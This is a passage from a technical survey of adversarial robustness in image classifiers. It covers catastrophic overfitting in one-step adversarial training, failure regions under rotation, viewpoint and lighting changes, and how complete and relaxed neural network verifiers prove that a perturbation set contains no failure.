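Predictions can become correct again at full size even when the failure set is not enclosed. If the margin in the running example were |δ₁ − 0.5| − 0.2, the failure set would be a vertical strip between δ₁ = 0.3 and δ₁ = 0.7. The margin along the ray to (1, 0) would be the same as before, so predictions there would still go from correct to wrong to correct. All four corners would also still be correct. But the strip would touch the top and bottom of B, so it would not be enclosed, and it would fill 20 per cent of B.

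Checking the whole edge would detect the strip but not the diamond, and a test along one ray cannot distinguish them. Kim and colleagues' and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's pictures of collapsed networks cannot show which shape is present either, because they show only two-dimensional slices.

Finding a path of wrong predictions from such a failure to a point outside B, like the paths Fawzi and colleagues built, would show that the failure is not enclosed. None of the experiments on catastrophic overfitting described here looked for such a path. The networks are wide enough for enclosed failures to be possible, so we don't know whether the failures inside the step are pockets, strips or parts of larger regions.

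### Explanations for the collapse

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear over the whole step. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measured the difference between the actual loss at the end of the step and the loss predicted from the slope at its start. This error rose abruptly when FGSM training collapsed and stayed negligible with a multi-step method. The running example has the same mismatch: extrapolating from the slope at δ = 0 gives a margin of −0.7 at (1, 0), but the true margin is 0.3.

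In later work, Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that the loss bends because gradients are concentrated in a few coordinates. They measure the effective number of coordinates as the square of ‖∇L‖₁/‖∇L‖₂, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. This number ranges from 1 to d. If a CIFAR-10 gradient has 30 equal entries and is zero elsewhere, the number is 30, and a step that moves all 3,072 values by the same amount makes an angle of about 84 degrees with the gradient. Most of the step is then in directions about which the gradient gives little information. During training, their method uses a norm closer to ℓ2 when gradients are concentrated.

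Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, emphasise the fixed step size, as Kim and colleagues did. When they plotted a collapsed network's FGSM accuracy against step size, it was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255. They call this *epsilon overfitting* because the network has adapted to particular step sizes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* makes a related comparison with backdoors, which are hidden patterns that trigger a response learned in training, and treats both the collapse and backdoors as overfitting to a trigger. This would fit the 11 per cent of images that FGSM corrected, because the step is computed from the correct label and can reveal it.

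*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it had learned to share between labels. The paper presents this loss as part of the mechanism of the collapse, but it could also be a result.

The newest account, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), concerns the network's weights. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Within one such interval, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The averaged weights remained robust. Pan then measured robustness and training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69 to 77 per cent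 along this line, but the training loss varied by at most 7.5 per cent, so minimising it would do little to reverse the change.

These explanations are largely compatible. A fixed-size attack leaves part of the perturbation set B untested, the weights can drift without much effect on the training loss, and the loss surface then bends in the untested part. The explanations do not yet account for why the drift begins when it does, or why it distorts the loss surface after FGSM training but not after one-step DeepFool training.

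### Prevention in 2026

One approach is to detect bending in the loss surface before robustness disappears. Teymourian and colleagues compare the direction of the loss gradient at the start of the training step with its direction at the end. This adds little computation because training already computes almost everything needed. In one FGSM run, the agreement between the two gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. In the running example, the gradients at (0, 0) and (1, 0) point towards each other, so the loss must peak somewhere between those points, though the peak may not be a failure.

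Their training method, SORA, shortens the step when the slope at its end no longer matches the slope at its start. It also draws a random step length for each pixel value, up to the chosen maximum. On PathMNIST, a medical image collection, SORA kept 35.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. Two earlier methods, N-FGSM and AAER, kept 1.9 per cent, although both had prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10. Searches over the settings of these and other methods found none that worked well on both collections.

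On PathMNIST, the size of the steps seems to matter more than their variety. Removing the random step lengths lowered SORA's accuracy against ten-step PGD only from 45.6 to 45.4 per cent, whereas removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.2 per cent. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had also found that more varied steps did not guarantee stability.

Pan instead lets the drift happen and then reverses it. When accuracy against ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with their running average. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without this reset and none of four with it, and AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.5 per cent. Four runs are too few to show that the method is reliable, because Pan calculates that they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The reset does not work for plain FGSM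 training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

On the standard datasets, one-step training can now be nearly as robust as multi-step training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with more than twenty methods, using the same network designs and settings. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step method reached 50.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack after 49 minutes of training, while PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5 per cent in just under two hours. Kim and colleagues' method, which prevents the collapse by checking intermediate points, reached 38.3 per cent, so preventing the collapse is not enough for the highest robustness.

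Detecting a collapse is even harder than the contrast between FGSM and PGD suggests. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86 per cent while ten-step PGD made most predictions wrong. Another of Pan's runs kept high accuracy against ten-step PGD on held-out images even though it had lost its robustness on the test images. Even 50 steps may be too few. For a method called ELLE, Pan and Yao report an average over three runs of 47 per cent accuracy against 50-step PGD and 32 per cent under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 9 and 25 points. If two of the runs did not collapse and had similar accuracy, the third kept about 37 per cent accuracy against PGD and only 3 per cent under AutoAttack.

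## Failure regions under rotation, viewpoint and lighting changes

Attacks such as PGD can change each pixel value independently. Tilting a camera by a few degrees changes most pixel values, but the angle alone determines all of these changes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out that a small rotation usually looks harmless to a person but can be very large when measured pixel by pixel.

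Researchers therefore describe such changes by a few parameters, such as a rotation angle or a brightness change. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write the altered image as a function of the original image and these parameters, and measure the size of a change by the size of the parameters. The permitted parameter values usually form a box, for example all angles from −30 to 30 degrees combined with all shifts of up to three pixels. The robust region and the failure set are then subsets of this box. Ordinary pixel changes are the special case with one parameter per pixel value.

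### A box of settings gives a curved set of images

A transformation can produce a non-convex set of images even when its parameter ranges over an interval, which is convex. For example, a strip of three pixels in which only the first is bright, (1, 0, 0), can be shifted to the right by t pixels, where t ranges from 0 to 2. For fractional shifts, software divides the brightness between neighbouring pixels, so t = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). As t increases, the images follow a straight line from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then another to (0, 0, 1). The average of the first and last images, (0.5, 0, 0.5), has two separate dim pixels. No shift produces it, so the set of images is not convex.

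Real images bend in the same way at many more places. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) follows one pixel in a traffic sign image as the camera turns sideways by up to 10 degrees. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey.

Because of this bending, even a linear classifier can have an enclosed failure in parameter space. Suppose a classifier fails on the three-pixel strip whenever the middle pixel is at least 0.6. In pixel space, the failures occupy one whole side of a flat boundary and extend to infinity. In parameter space, they fill the interval from t = 0.6 to t = 1.4, with correct predictions on both sides. With two parameters, the images form a curved surface, and a flat boundary can cut off a cap that is an enclosed failure in the parameter box.

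The width limit for enclosed failures offers little protection here, because two parameters make the classifier in effect a function of only two inputs.

### Maps of confidence over viewpoints

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, mapped how four ImageNet networks respond to changes of viewpoint. They took 100 three-dimensional models of objects from 10 classes and rendered each at azimuths (the camera's direction around the object) from 0 to 360 degrees and elevations from −10 to 90 degrees, both in steps of 3 degrees. Each map needed about 4,000 images, and the whole study needed 1.6 million network evaluations.

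Some maps contain what Hamdi and Ghanem call *semantic traps*, which are low-confidence regions surrounded by high-confidence ones. Inception v3 was very confident over large areas, but its confidence dropped sharply in the middle of them, more clearly for a chair than for a cup. In one case, a small change in the viewing angle around a teapot reduced the model's confidence in "teapot" from 100 per cent to almost zero, although people in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle.

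These maps show the confidence in the correct label, not the margin. With 1,000 labels, a confidence of 0.3 can still be the highest, so a pale patch is not necessarily a failure. The left and right sides of each map show the same viewpoints, at 0 and 360 degrees, so a patch that touches one side continues on the other. Only the lowest and highest elevations bound the perturbation set.

Some low-confidence areas remained after Hamdi and Ghanem averaged the maps over several networks and objects. They suggest that ImageNet contains few photographs from those angles, which would mean the low confidence comes partly from the data.

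### Growing a box from one viewpoint

With eight parameters and 180 points for each, a full map would require about 10¹⁸ images. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore start with a tiny box around one viewpoint and enlarge it step by step.

With a single parameter, the box is an interval from a to b. The simplest version of the algorithm adjusts a and b to increase the total confidence inside the interval minus a penalty on its length, since the interval could grow forever without the penalty. The upper end b moves outwards as long as the confidence there exceeds a constant λ times the interval's length, and the lower end a follows the same rule. A second version adjusts the box so that confidence is high inside it and low in the thin shell between it and a slightly larger box. A third version also uses the slope of the confidence at the corners.

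The algorithm moves each side of the box using the average confidence over that side, which it estimates from the box's corners. With two parameters, the box has four corners, so each step of the simplest version evaluates only four viewpoints.

Growing the box therefore takes little computation, but the box can expand over a trap without any corner landing in it. In the running example, a square growing around δ = 0 would cover the diamond this way. Hamdi and Ghanem define a robust box as one with high average confidence and low variance, but their update steps do not check whether the interior meets either condition.

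A single box also leaves out the other pieces of the safe set. Suppose a network recognises a chair from the front and back but not from the sides, and each of the two safe areas is a rectangle covering a fifth of the map. A box that grows from a front view and stops at the failures covers at most a fifth of the map and gives no information about the back. If a safe area is curved or L-shaped, a box inside it misses part of that area too.

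Hamdi and Ghanem summarise each network by its average box size, as a share of the map, over four starting points, all objects and the three versions of the algorithm. The averages were 16.8 per cent for ResNet-50, 9.7 for VGG-11, 8.9 for AlexNet and 7.9 for Inception v3, which had the lowest error on ordinary photographs. In the chair example, this average could not exceed 20 per cent, although 40 per cent of the viewpoints are safe. The comparison may also favour ResNet-50, because the researchers used a ResNet's average confidence to choose the objects.

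### Grid search finds what gradients miss

Engstrom and colleagues searched for failures among rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the image's width and height. Their grid had 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations. They compared it with 200 steps of gradient search over the same three parameters and with the worst of ten random settings. The table gives the percentage of test images that standard networks still labelled correctly:

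| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

For at least 59 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, the grid contained a failure that gradient search missed. Ten random guesses found failures in more images than gradient search did on all three datasets.

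Plots of the loss over angle and shift show many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks, but they have large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. In pixel space, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found peaks of similar height from many starting points. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that local peaks are a serious obstacle for rotations and shifts because the search has so few parameters. With only one parameter, for instance, a search cannot go around a dip in the loss.

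They also rotated 50 random photographs, without shifting them, and plotted the angles that fool ImageNet networks. The failing angles are "nonconvex and not contiguous". Many images fail over several separate intervals, with correct predictions between them. If only the angle varies, a failing interval that reaches neither end of the range is enclosed by correct predictions. It may connect to another failing interval if the image can also be shifted.

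The failures are also common. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 60.9 per cent of images correctly when each was transformed with one random setting, so failures filled about 39 per cent of the average parameter box. That share includes images that the network mislabelled from the start. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ pixel attacks had only 6.0 per cent accuracy on the grid. Training on the worst of ten random settings and taking a majority vote over several transformed copies of each image raised grid accuracy to 82 per cent.

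### Between the grid points

The angles in this grid are 2 degrees apart, so an interval of failures 1 degree wide has an even chance of falling between them. A box-shaped failure region that is half as wide as the grid spacing in all three parameters and lies at a random position has a one in eight chance of containing a grid point.

A finer grid did not find failures in many more images. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports only slightly lower accuracy with 7,500 settings than with 775. This comparison counts images with at least one failure, so it would not reveal further small failures in images that had already failed.

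Mohapatra and colleagues point out that even a grid of a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees leaves gaps in which the network may fail. A program can, however, test every shift by whole pixels, because there are finitely many.

The tool Semantify-NN handles continuous settings by placing extra layers in front of the network that turn the settings into an image. For brightness and contrast, these layers are exact. If a pixel has value x, a contrast change c and a brightness change b turn it into t = (1 + c)x + b, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped value equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), so two neurons per pixel value are enough. The combined network takes only b and c as inputs, and existing verification programs can bound its margin over a whole range of settings. If the classifier is a ReLU network, so is the combined network, and its failure set in the plane of b and c therefore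 consists of finitely many polygons.

The ranges Semantify-NN proved safe were about 100 to 1,000 times larger than those obtained by first converting the same changes into an ℓp ball of pixel changes. Splitting the range of settings into parts enlarged the proven ranges by another 100 to 300 per cent.

Rotation is harder because the position each pixel takes its value from depends on the sine and cosine of the angle. Semantify-NN approximates these operations one by one, and *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) notes that the resulting bounds are often too loose to be useful.

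Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, treat the whole rotation as a single function of the angle, as an earlier tool called DeepG did. For each pixel and each short interval of angles, their program, Super-DeepG, works in three steps:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles and fits one straight line below these values and another above them.
2. It calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
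3. It divides the interval into small parts, checks the gap in the middle of each, and moves the lines outwards far enough to cover any change between these checks.

For example, if each part is 0.1 degrees wide and the gap changes by at most 0.4 per degree, the gap anywhere in a part is within 0.02 of the gap at its middle.

The lines enclose every rotated image but also images that no rotation produces, because one pixel can be near its upper line while its neighbour is near its lower one. The verifier may therefore fail to prove an image safe even though no rotation changes the prediction.

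Shorter intervals reduce this problem. With rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and intervals of 6 degrees, Super-DeepG proved 86 of 100 MNIST images safe. With 1-degree intervals, it proved 98 safe, which was every image the network labelled correctly without rotation. The 12 extra images therefore had no failures in this range of rotations. The finer calculation took 0.4 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG on an ordinary processor.

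Larger images remain difficult to certify. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 65 of the 74 CIFAR-10 images that a network labelled correctly. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it certified 18 per cent of the test images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

### Moving the camera

Durand and colleagues extend this kind of proof to a camera that turns or moves in front of a flat object such as a road sign. A formula gives each pixel's value for every camera position, and the program again encloses it between straight lines, this time with a bend where needed. The share of MNIST images certified fell quickly as the range of sideways turns grew:

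| Largest turn | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, per cent | 76 | 68 | 57 | 41 | 25 | 0 |

Wider ranges make the enclosure looser, so the zero at 10 degrees does not show that every digit has a failure within that range. Durand and colleagues recommend splitting the range, which helped Cohen and colleagues with rotations.

They also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible to an approaching aircraft. They could certify only 16 per cent of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree.

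In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) searched for failures in a landing system. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway, and a program calculates the aircraft's position from them. They counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure, and varied the camera's roll angle and the contrast on 100 images. Gradient search did no better than random sampling when only the angle varied, and did worse when the contrast varied too. This agrees with the results of Engstrom and colleagues on simpler tasks.

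A method called DIRECT worked better than gradient search. It divides the parameter box into rectangles, tests their centres and subdivides the most promising ones. With roll limited to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, DIRECT raised the median position error above 1,000 metres within two seconds, while the median under gradient search stayed at about 500 metres. For the most extreme rolls and contrast changes tested, DIRECT found a failure for nearly every image.

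Theau and Ducoffe report that ten rounds of DIRECT excluded more than 80 per cent of the search area. They describe the excluded part as mathematically safe, which is too strong. Among rectangles of equal size, standard DIRECT subdivides only those with the largest error at the centre. The worst point may lie in another rectangle, which the method may return to later. DIRECT also searches for the single worst setting, so a rectangle it skips can contain a less severe failure.

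### Viewpoint failures in recent models

Some viewpoints hide an object's shape so well that no classifier could recognise it. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for viewpoints where a small turn greatly changes a model's internal description of the image. They used nine general-purpose vision models and pictures of household objects taken every 5 degrees. A side table had no such viewpoints, while a painting had two, both edge-on. So unstable viewpoints can form narrow, separate intervals within a full turn.

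The study calls these edge-on views accidental and distinguishes them from views that are merely rare in training data. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, ranked the correct label among its top five for 69 per cent of stable views, 43 per cent of rare ones and 3 per cent of accidental ones. The sets of accidental views overlapped moderately across the nine models, averaging 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sets of rare views hardly overlapped, at 0.12, so one model's failures on rare views are a poor guide to another's.

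Errors do not always grow with the rotation angle. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) tests a vision-language model that estimates which way objects face. Rotating the image by 90 or 270 degrees raised the error about the vertical axis to roughly 84 degrees. Rotating it by 180 degrees kept the vertical axis aligned and mainly affected estimates of the horizontal direction. The results at these three angles suggest two separate failure intervals for errors about the vertical axis, with a range of lower error between them. Other models may not recover at 180 degrees. In a case study of one photograph in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Gemma-3 described the original scene at 60 degrees but invented unrelated scenes at 180 and 270 degrees.

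Models that control robots are also sensitive to the camera's position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which camera changes cut success rates from over 90 per cent to below 30. In simulations for *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), the camera moved around the robot from −90 to 90 degrees in 5-degree steps. At positions not used in training, the model GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 28.4 per cent of attempts, and in 38.4 per cent with the paper's method for handling camera changes. Because the training data came from separate camera positions, the robot's successes could form separate regions around them, but an average over all the new positions cannot show this.

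## Proving that a perturbation set contains no failure

Programs such as Super-DeepG turn a range of angles into a set of images, then use a verifier to prove that the network labels every image in the set correctly. The verifier computes a lower bound, a number guaranteed to be no higher than the lowest margin in the perturbation set B. If the lower bound is positive, B contains no failure.

### Interval bounds

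The simplest way to get a lower bound on the margin is interval arithmetic, which Liang and colleagues applied to the boundary of an input set. In the running example, it is enough to prove that small perturbation sets contain no failure. If each coordinate changes by at most 0.25, the neuron ReLU(0.5 − δ₁) outputs at least 0.25 and the other three output at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05.

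The method can also fail on a network that has no failures. Suppose a network has a single input t between −1 and 1, and its margin is

h(t) = ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) + 0.1

This equals t + 1.1 when t is negative and 1.1 otherwise. The lowest margin is 0.1, at t = −1, so every prediction is correct. But interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(t + 1) between 0 and 2 and ReLU(t) between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on h of only 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9.

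A negative lower bound like this one leaves safety unproved, but it does not show that the network is unsafe. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it allows combinations of values that never occur together. Here, ReLU(t + 1) is 0 only at t = −1, and ReLU(t) is 1 only at t = 1, so no input produces both values. To show that a network is unsafe, we need an input at which the margin is zero or negative.

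Cutting the interval at t = 0 is enough to complete the proof:

| Values of t | ReLU(t + 1) | ReLU(t) | Lower bound on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.9 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |

Both halves have a positive lower bound, and together they cover every value of t.

### Straight lines in place of a ReLU

Linear relaxation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. A ReLU is *settled* on B if its input z has the same sign throughout B, which makes it linear there. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is *unsettled*, and the verifier encloses it between straight lines. ReLU(z) lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its values at l and u, and on or above the line αz for any slope α from 0 to 1.

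In the example, ReLU(t + 1) is settled and equals t + 1. ReLU(t) is unsettled and is at most (t + 1)/2. Therefore

h(t) ≥ (t + 1) − (t + 1)/2 + 0.1 = (t + 1)/2 + 0.1

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.1, at t = −1. This proves the network safe without splitting the interval, because t stays in the formula until the last step.

For a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unsettled ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU adds to the margin and with its upper line if the ReLU subtracts from the margin. This gives an affine function of the input that never exceeds the margin in B. If B is a box, the function's minimum over B is as easy to compute as a linear classifier's.

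The slopes α can differ between neurons, and some choices give a higher bound than others. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2025 neural network verification competition, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

### The limit of convex relaxation

Even the best slopes are sometimes not enough. Consider another margin on the interval from −1 to 1:

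k(t) = ReLU(2t) − ReLU(t) + 0.1

This is the same function as ReLU(t) + 0.1, so the lowest margin is again 0.1. Both neurons are unsettled. At t = 0, the lines allow ReLU(2t) to be 0 while ReLU(t) is 0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.4. ReLU(t) is actually 0 there, and running the network gives a margin of 0.1.

No other choice of lines can improve on −0.4. The lines 0, z and u(z − l)/(u − l) form a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set must include the whole triangle, so it also allows the false combination at t = 0.

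Methods that consider several neurons together can give tighter bounds. Here, using the fact that ReLU(2t) is twice ReLU(t) would raise the bound to 0.1. To tighten bounds in this way, α,β-CROWN adds inequalities called cutting planes that link neurons. Minimizing over the smallest convex set containing every combination of values that the network can produce on B would give the exact minimum. But that set can have a vast number of faces, and finding a usable description of it is in general as hard as the original problem.

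### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats the cut that worked for h until no subproblem remains open. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm. It computes a lower bound for the whole problem and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it picks an unsettled ReLU and creates two subproblems, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. It computes a lower bound for each, sets aside those with positive bounds and splits the rest again. Some verifiers instead cut B itself into smaller boxes. For k, both kinds of split give the same two halves, and on each half the margin is linear and at least 0.1.

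The subproblems form a tree. The search proves a network safe on B only when every branch ends in a subproblem with a positive bound, and it stops as soon as it finds a failure.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains a version based on linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. The verifier drops the requirement that each unsettled ReLU output exactly the right value, then searches for a failure that satisfies the remaining linear conditions. If there is no solution, the subproblem is safe. If the solution it finds also satisfies the dropped requirements, it is a real failure. Otherwise, the verifier splits a ReLU and tries again. Once every ReLU is settled, no requirements are dropped, so the answer is exact.

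In the running example, a linear program that minimises the margin over the whole square finds (0.5, 0), the centre of the diamond that FGSM steps over. All four ReLUs add to the margin, so only their lower bounding lines affect the minimum, and the exact ReLU values satisfy those bounds.

A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves safety or finds a failure. Branch and bound on ReLUs is complete, while a single pass of interval bounds or linear relaxation is not.

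### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", each with three terms. Let each variable be an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not xᵢ" is then 1 − xᵢ. Define the margin as the sum of two kinds of terms:

- for each condition, ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three terms
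- for each variable, ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1).

These terms are never negative. The term for a variable is the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, so it is zero only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. When every variable is 0 or 1, the term for a condition is zero if the condition holds and 1 otherwise. The margin therefore reaches zero, which counts as a failure, only at inputs that solve the puzzle.

A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would thus solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, exact verification is NP-hard, and a fast verifier would also let us quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, note that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks and undecidable for neural networks in general.

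The same argument limits convex relaxation. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so if a relaxation of moderate size were always exact and easy to construct, they could use it to solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Unsettled ReLUs and running time

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the networks that people want to verify are often much easier. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of unsettled ReLUs, since a settled one never needs splitting. Thirty unsettled ReLUs have more than a billion combinations of on and off, and each additional one doubles that number.

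Branch and bound usually visits only a tiny fraction of these combinations, because a positive bound near the top of the tree removes everything below it. Ren and colleagues list tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 for five image classifiers, the smallest of which has 512 ReLUs.

A smaller perturbation set narrows the range of every neuron's input, so fewer ReLUs have inputs that could be either positive or negative. Tighter bounds in the early layers have the same effect on later layers. This is one reason splitting a range of rotations into short intervals helped Cohen and colleagues so much.

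Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. For example, a neuron whose input z stays between 1 and 3 is settled and outputs z. We could replace it with ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2, which also equals z but contains two unsettled ReLUs. The program Relusplitter makes such changes to create harder tests for verifiers. In the 2025 competition, the verifier nnenum solved all 186 problems from ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but only 10.9 per cent of the Relusplitter problems. Some Relusplitter problems come from ACAS Xu and others from image networks, so the added ReLUs may not explain the whole difference.

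### Enclosed and scattered failures

A complete verifier gives the same answer whether a failure region is enclosed, reaches the edge of B or consists of many separate pieces. Its subproblems together cover every change in B, and it sets a subproblem aside only after proving that it contains no failure. The proof does not depend on whether a path connects one point to another. Checking only the edge of B is not enough to rule out failures inside it, unless the network has a special property such as being an open map.

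An attack depends much more on shape. If the margin rises on the way to a small pocket of failures, the attack moves away or settles in another local minimum. More starting points help only if one of them falls where the margin slopes down into the pocket.

The SAT ReLU benchmark from the 2025 competition is an extreme example of this difference. Its 100 networks encode random 3-SAT puzzles in much the same way as above, and half of the puzzles have a solution. Every failure is a single isolated point at a corner of the box. Four verifiers found a failure for all 50 solvable puzzles, and three of them also proved the other 50 networks safe. SobolBox, which samples points and then improves them by optimisation, found a failure for 10 of the 50 solvable puzzles.

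α,β-CROWN also found the planted failures in all 50 problems of that year's SoundnessBench. Its own developers proposed that benchmark, and two other verifiers wrongly reported some of the networks as safe.

Completeness does not limit how long a program takes to answer. Ren and colleagues ran several programs on 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. α,β-CROWN proved 364 safe and found 7 failures. Oliva, which first explores the branches most likely to contain a failure, proved 284 safe and found 44 failures. Therefore, at least 37 of the problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided or could not finish in time had a failure.

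### When the perturbation set is not convex

Linear relaxation requires minimizing an affine function over B. This is easy when B is a box, but B has a more complicated shape when an attacker can change only a few pixels. If at most five of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can change, B is a union of about 2.4 trillion five-dimensional boxes, one for each choice of five pixels, and all of them meet at the unchanged image.

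Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) derive the convex hull of this set, the smallest convex set that contains it, in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. If at most n pixels can change, each by at most 1 in either direction, the convex hull consists of all changes that move each pixel by at most 1 and whose absolute values add up to at most n. If a pixel is closer to one end of its legal range than to the other, the same result holds after rescaling each direction separately. The theorem also extends to colour images, where changing a pixel can alter all three of its values.

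An affine function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, so the first step of the calculation loses nothing. The minimum is also easy to find: the verifier works out how far each pixel could lower the function and adds up the n largest reductions. Take the function 5δ₁ + 3δ₂ + δ₃ + 8.5, with at most two of the three coordinates changing:

| Set used for the bound | Lowest value |
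|---|---|
| Few-pixel set or its convex hull | 8.5 − 5 − 3 = 0.5 |
| Box alone | 8.5 − 5 − 3 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values at most 2, without the box | 8.5 − 2 × 5 = −1.5 |

Only the convex hull gives a positive bound. The set in the last row is a poor substitute for the hull, even when their volumes are almost equal. With 20 pixels, of which two can change, its volume is only about 0.002 per cent larger. But the extra volume lies in sharp corners where a single pixel can change by 2, twice the permitted amount, and an affine function can be very low there.

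Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added their calculation to CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel changes. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its most difficult benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

The convex hull can still contain failures that B does not. Suppose only one of two coordinates can change, by at most 1, and the margin is |δ₁ − 0.4| + |δ₂ − 0.4| − 0.2. Along both axes the margin is at least 0.2, so B is safe. But the hull includes the change (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is −0.2. A proof by linear relaxation alone would hold for the whole hull, so no such proof exists here. The verifier has to treat the two axes as separate subproblems, and interval bounds then prove each one safe.

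### Discarding the safe part of the input set

Branch and bound can waste effort on parts of B that are already known to be safe. Koller and colleagues reduce this waste by repeatedly shrinking the input set. Their method encloses all the outputs the network could produce, works out which inputs could lead to an unsafe output within that enclosure, and discards the rest before repeating the process on the smaller set.

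The method represents sets as zonotopes, which are projections of a higher-dimensional cube. The input set and the output enclosure are projections of the same cube, so a condition on the outputs becomes a condition on the inputs. In one example, an output is unsafe if its first coordinate is at least 1.5. A single step reduces the square of inputs to a triangle in one corner, with an eighth of the square's area.

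The same idea proves that the margin k is positive without any split. On the interval from −1 to 1, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.4 but also shows that any failure must lie between −0.8 and 0.27. On this shorter interval, the upper line for ReLU(t) is lower, and the bound rises to −0.1. Any failure must now lie between −0.4 and 0.06. A third calculation, on this interval, gives a bound of 0.05, which completes the proof.

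The remaining input set is always convex, so if there are failures at opposite ends of B, the set has to include everything between them until a split separates them. The shape of the failure set can therefore affect how much work the method saves, but not its result. In the worst case, the number of subproblems still grows exponentially.

Koller and colleagues built the method into the verifier CORA. At the 2025 competition, CORA solved every SAT ReLU problem but only 5 per cent of the problems with large CIFAR-100 networks, so shrinking the input set is not enough to make large networks tractable. That year, α,β-CROWN gained a related technique called Clip-and-Verify. Its developers say it can more than halve the total time needed to prove that a neural controller keeps a system stable.

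### Skipping steps in the search tree

BMiner, a program by Ren and colleagues, saves time in a different way. Along most paths down the search tree, the lower bound rises with each split until it becomes positive. Ordinary branch and bound recomputes the bound after every split, although only the split that makes it positive matters.

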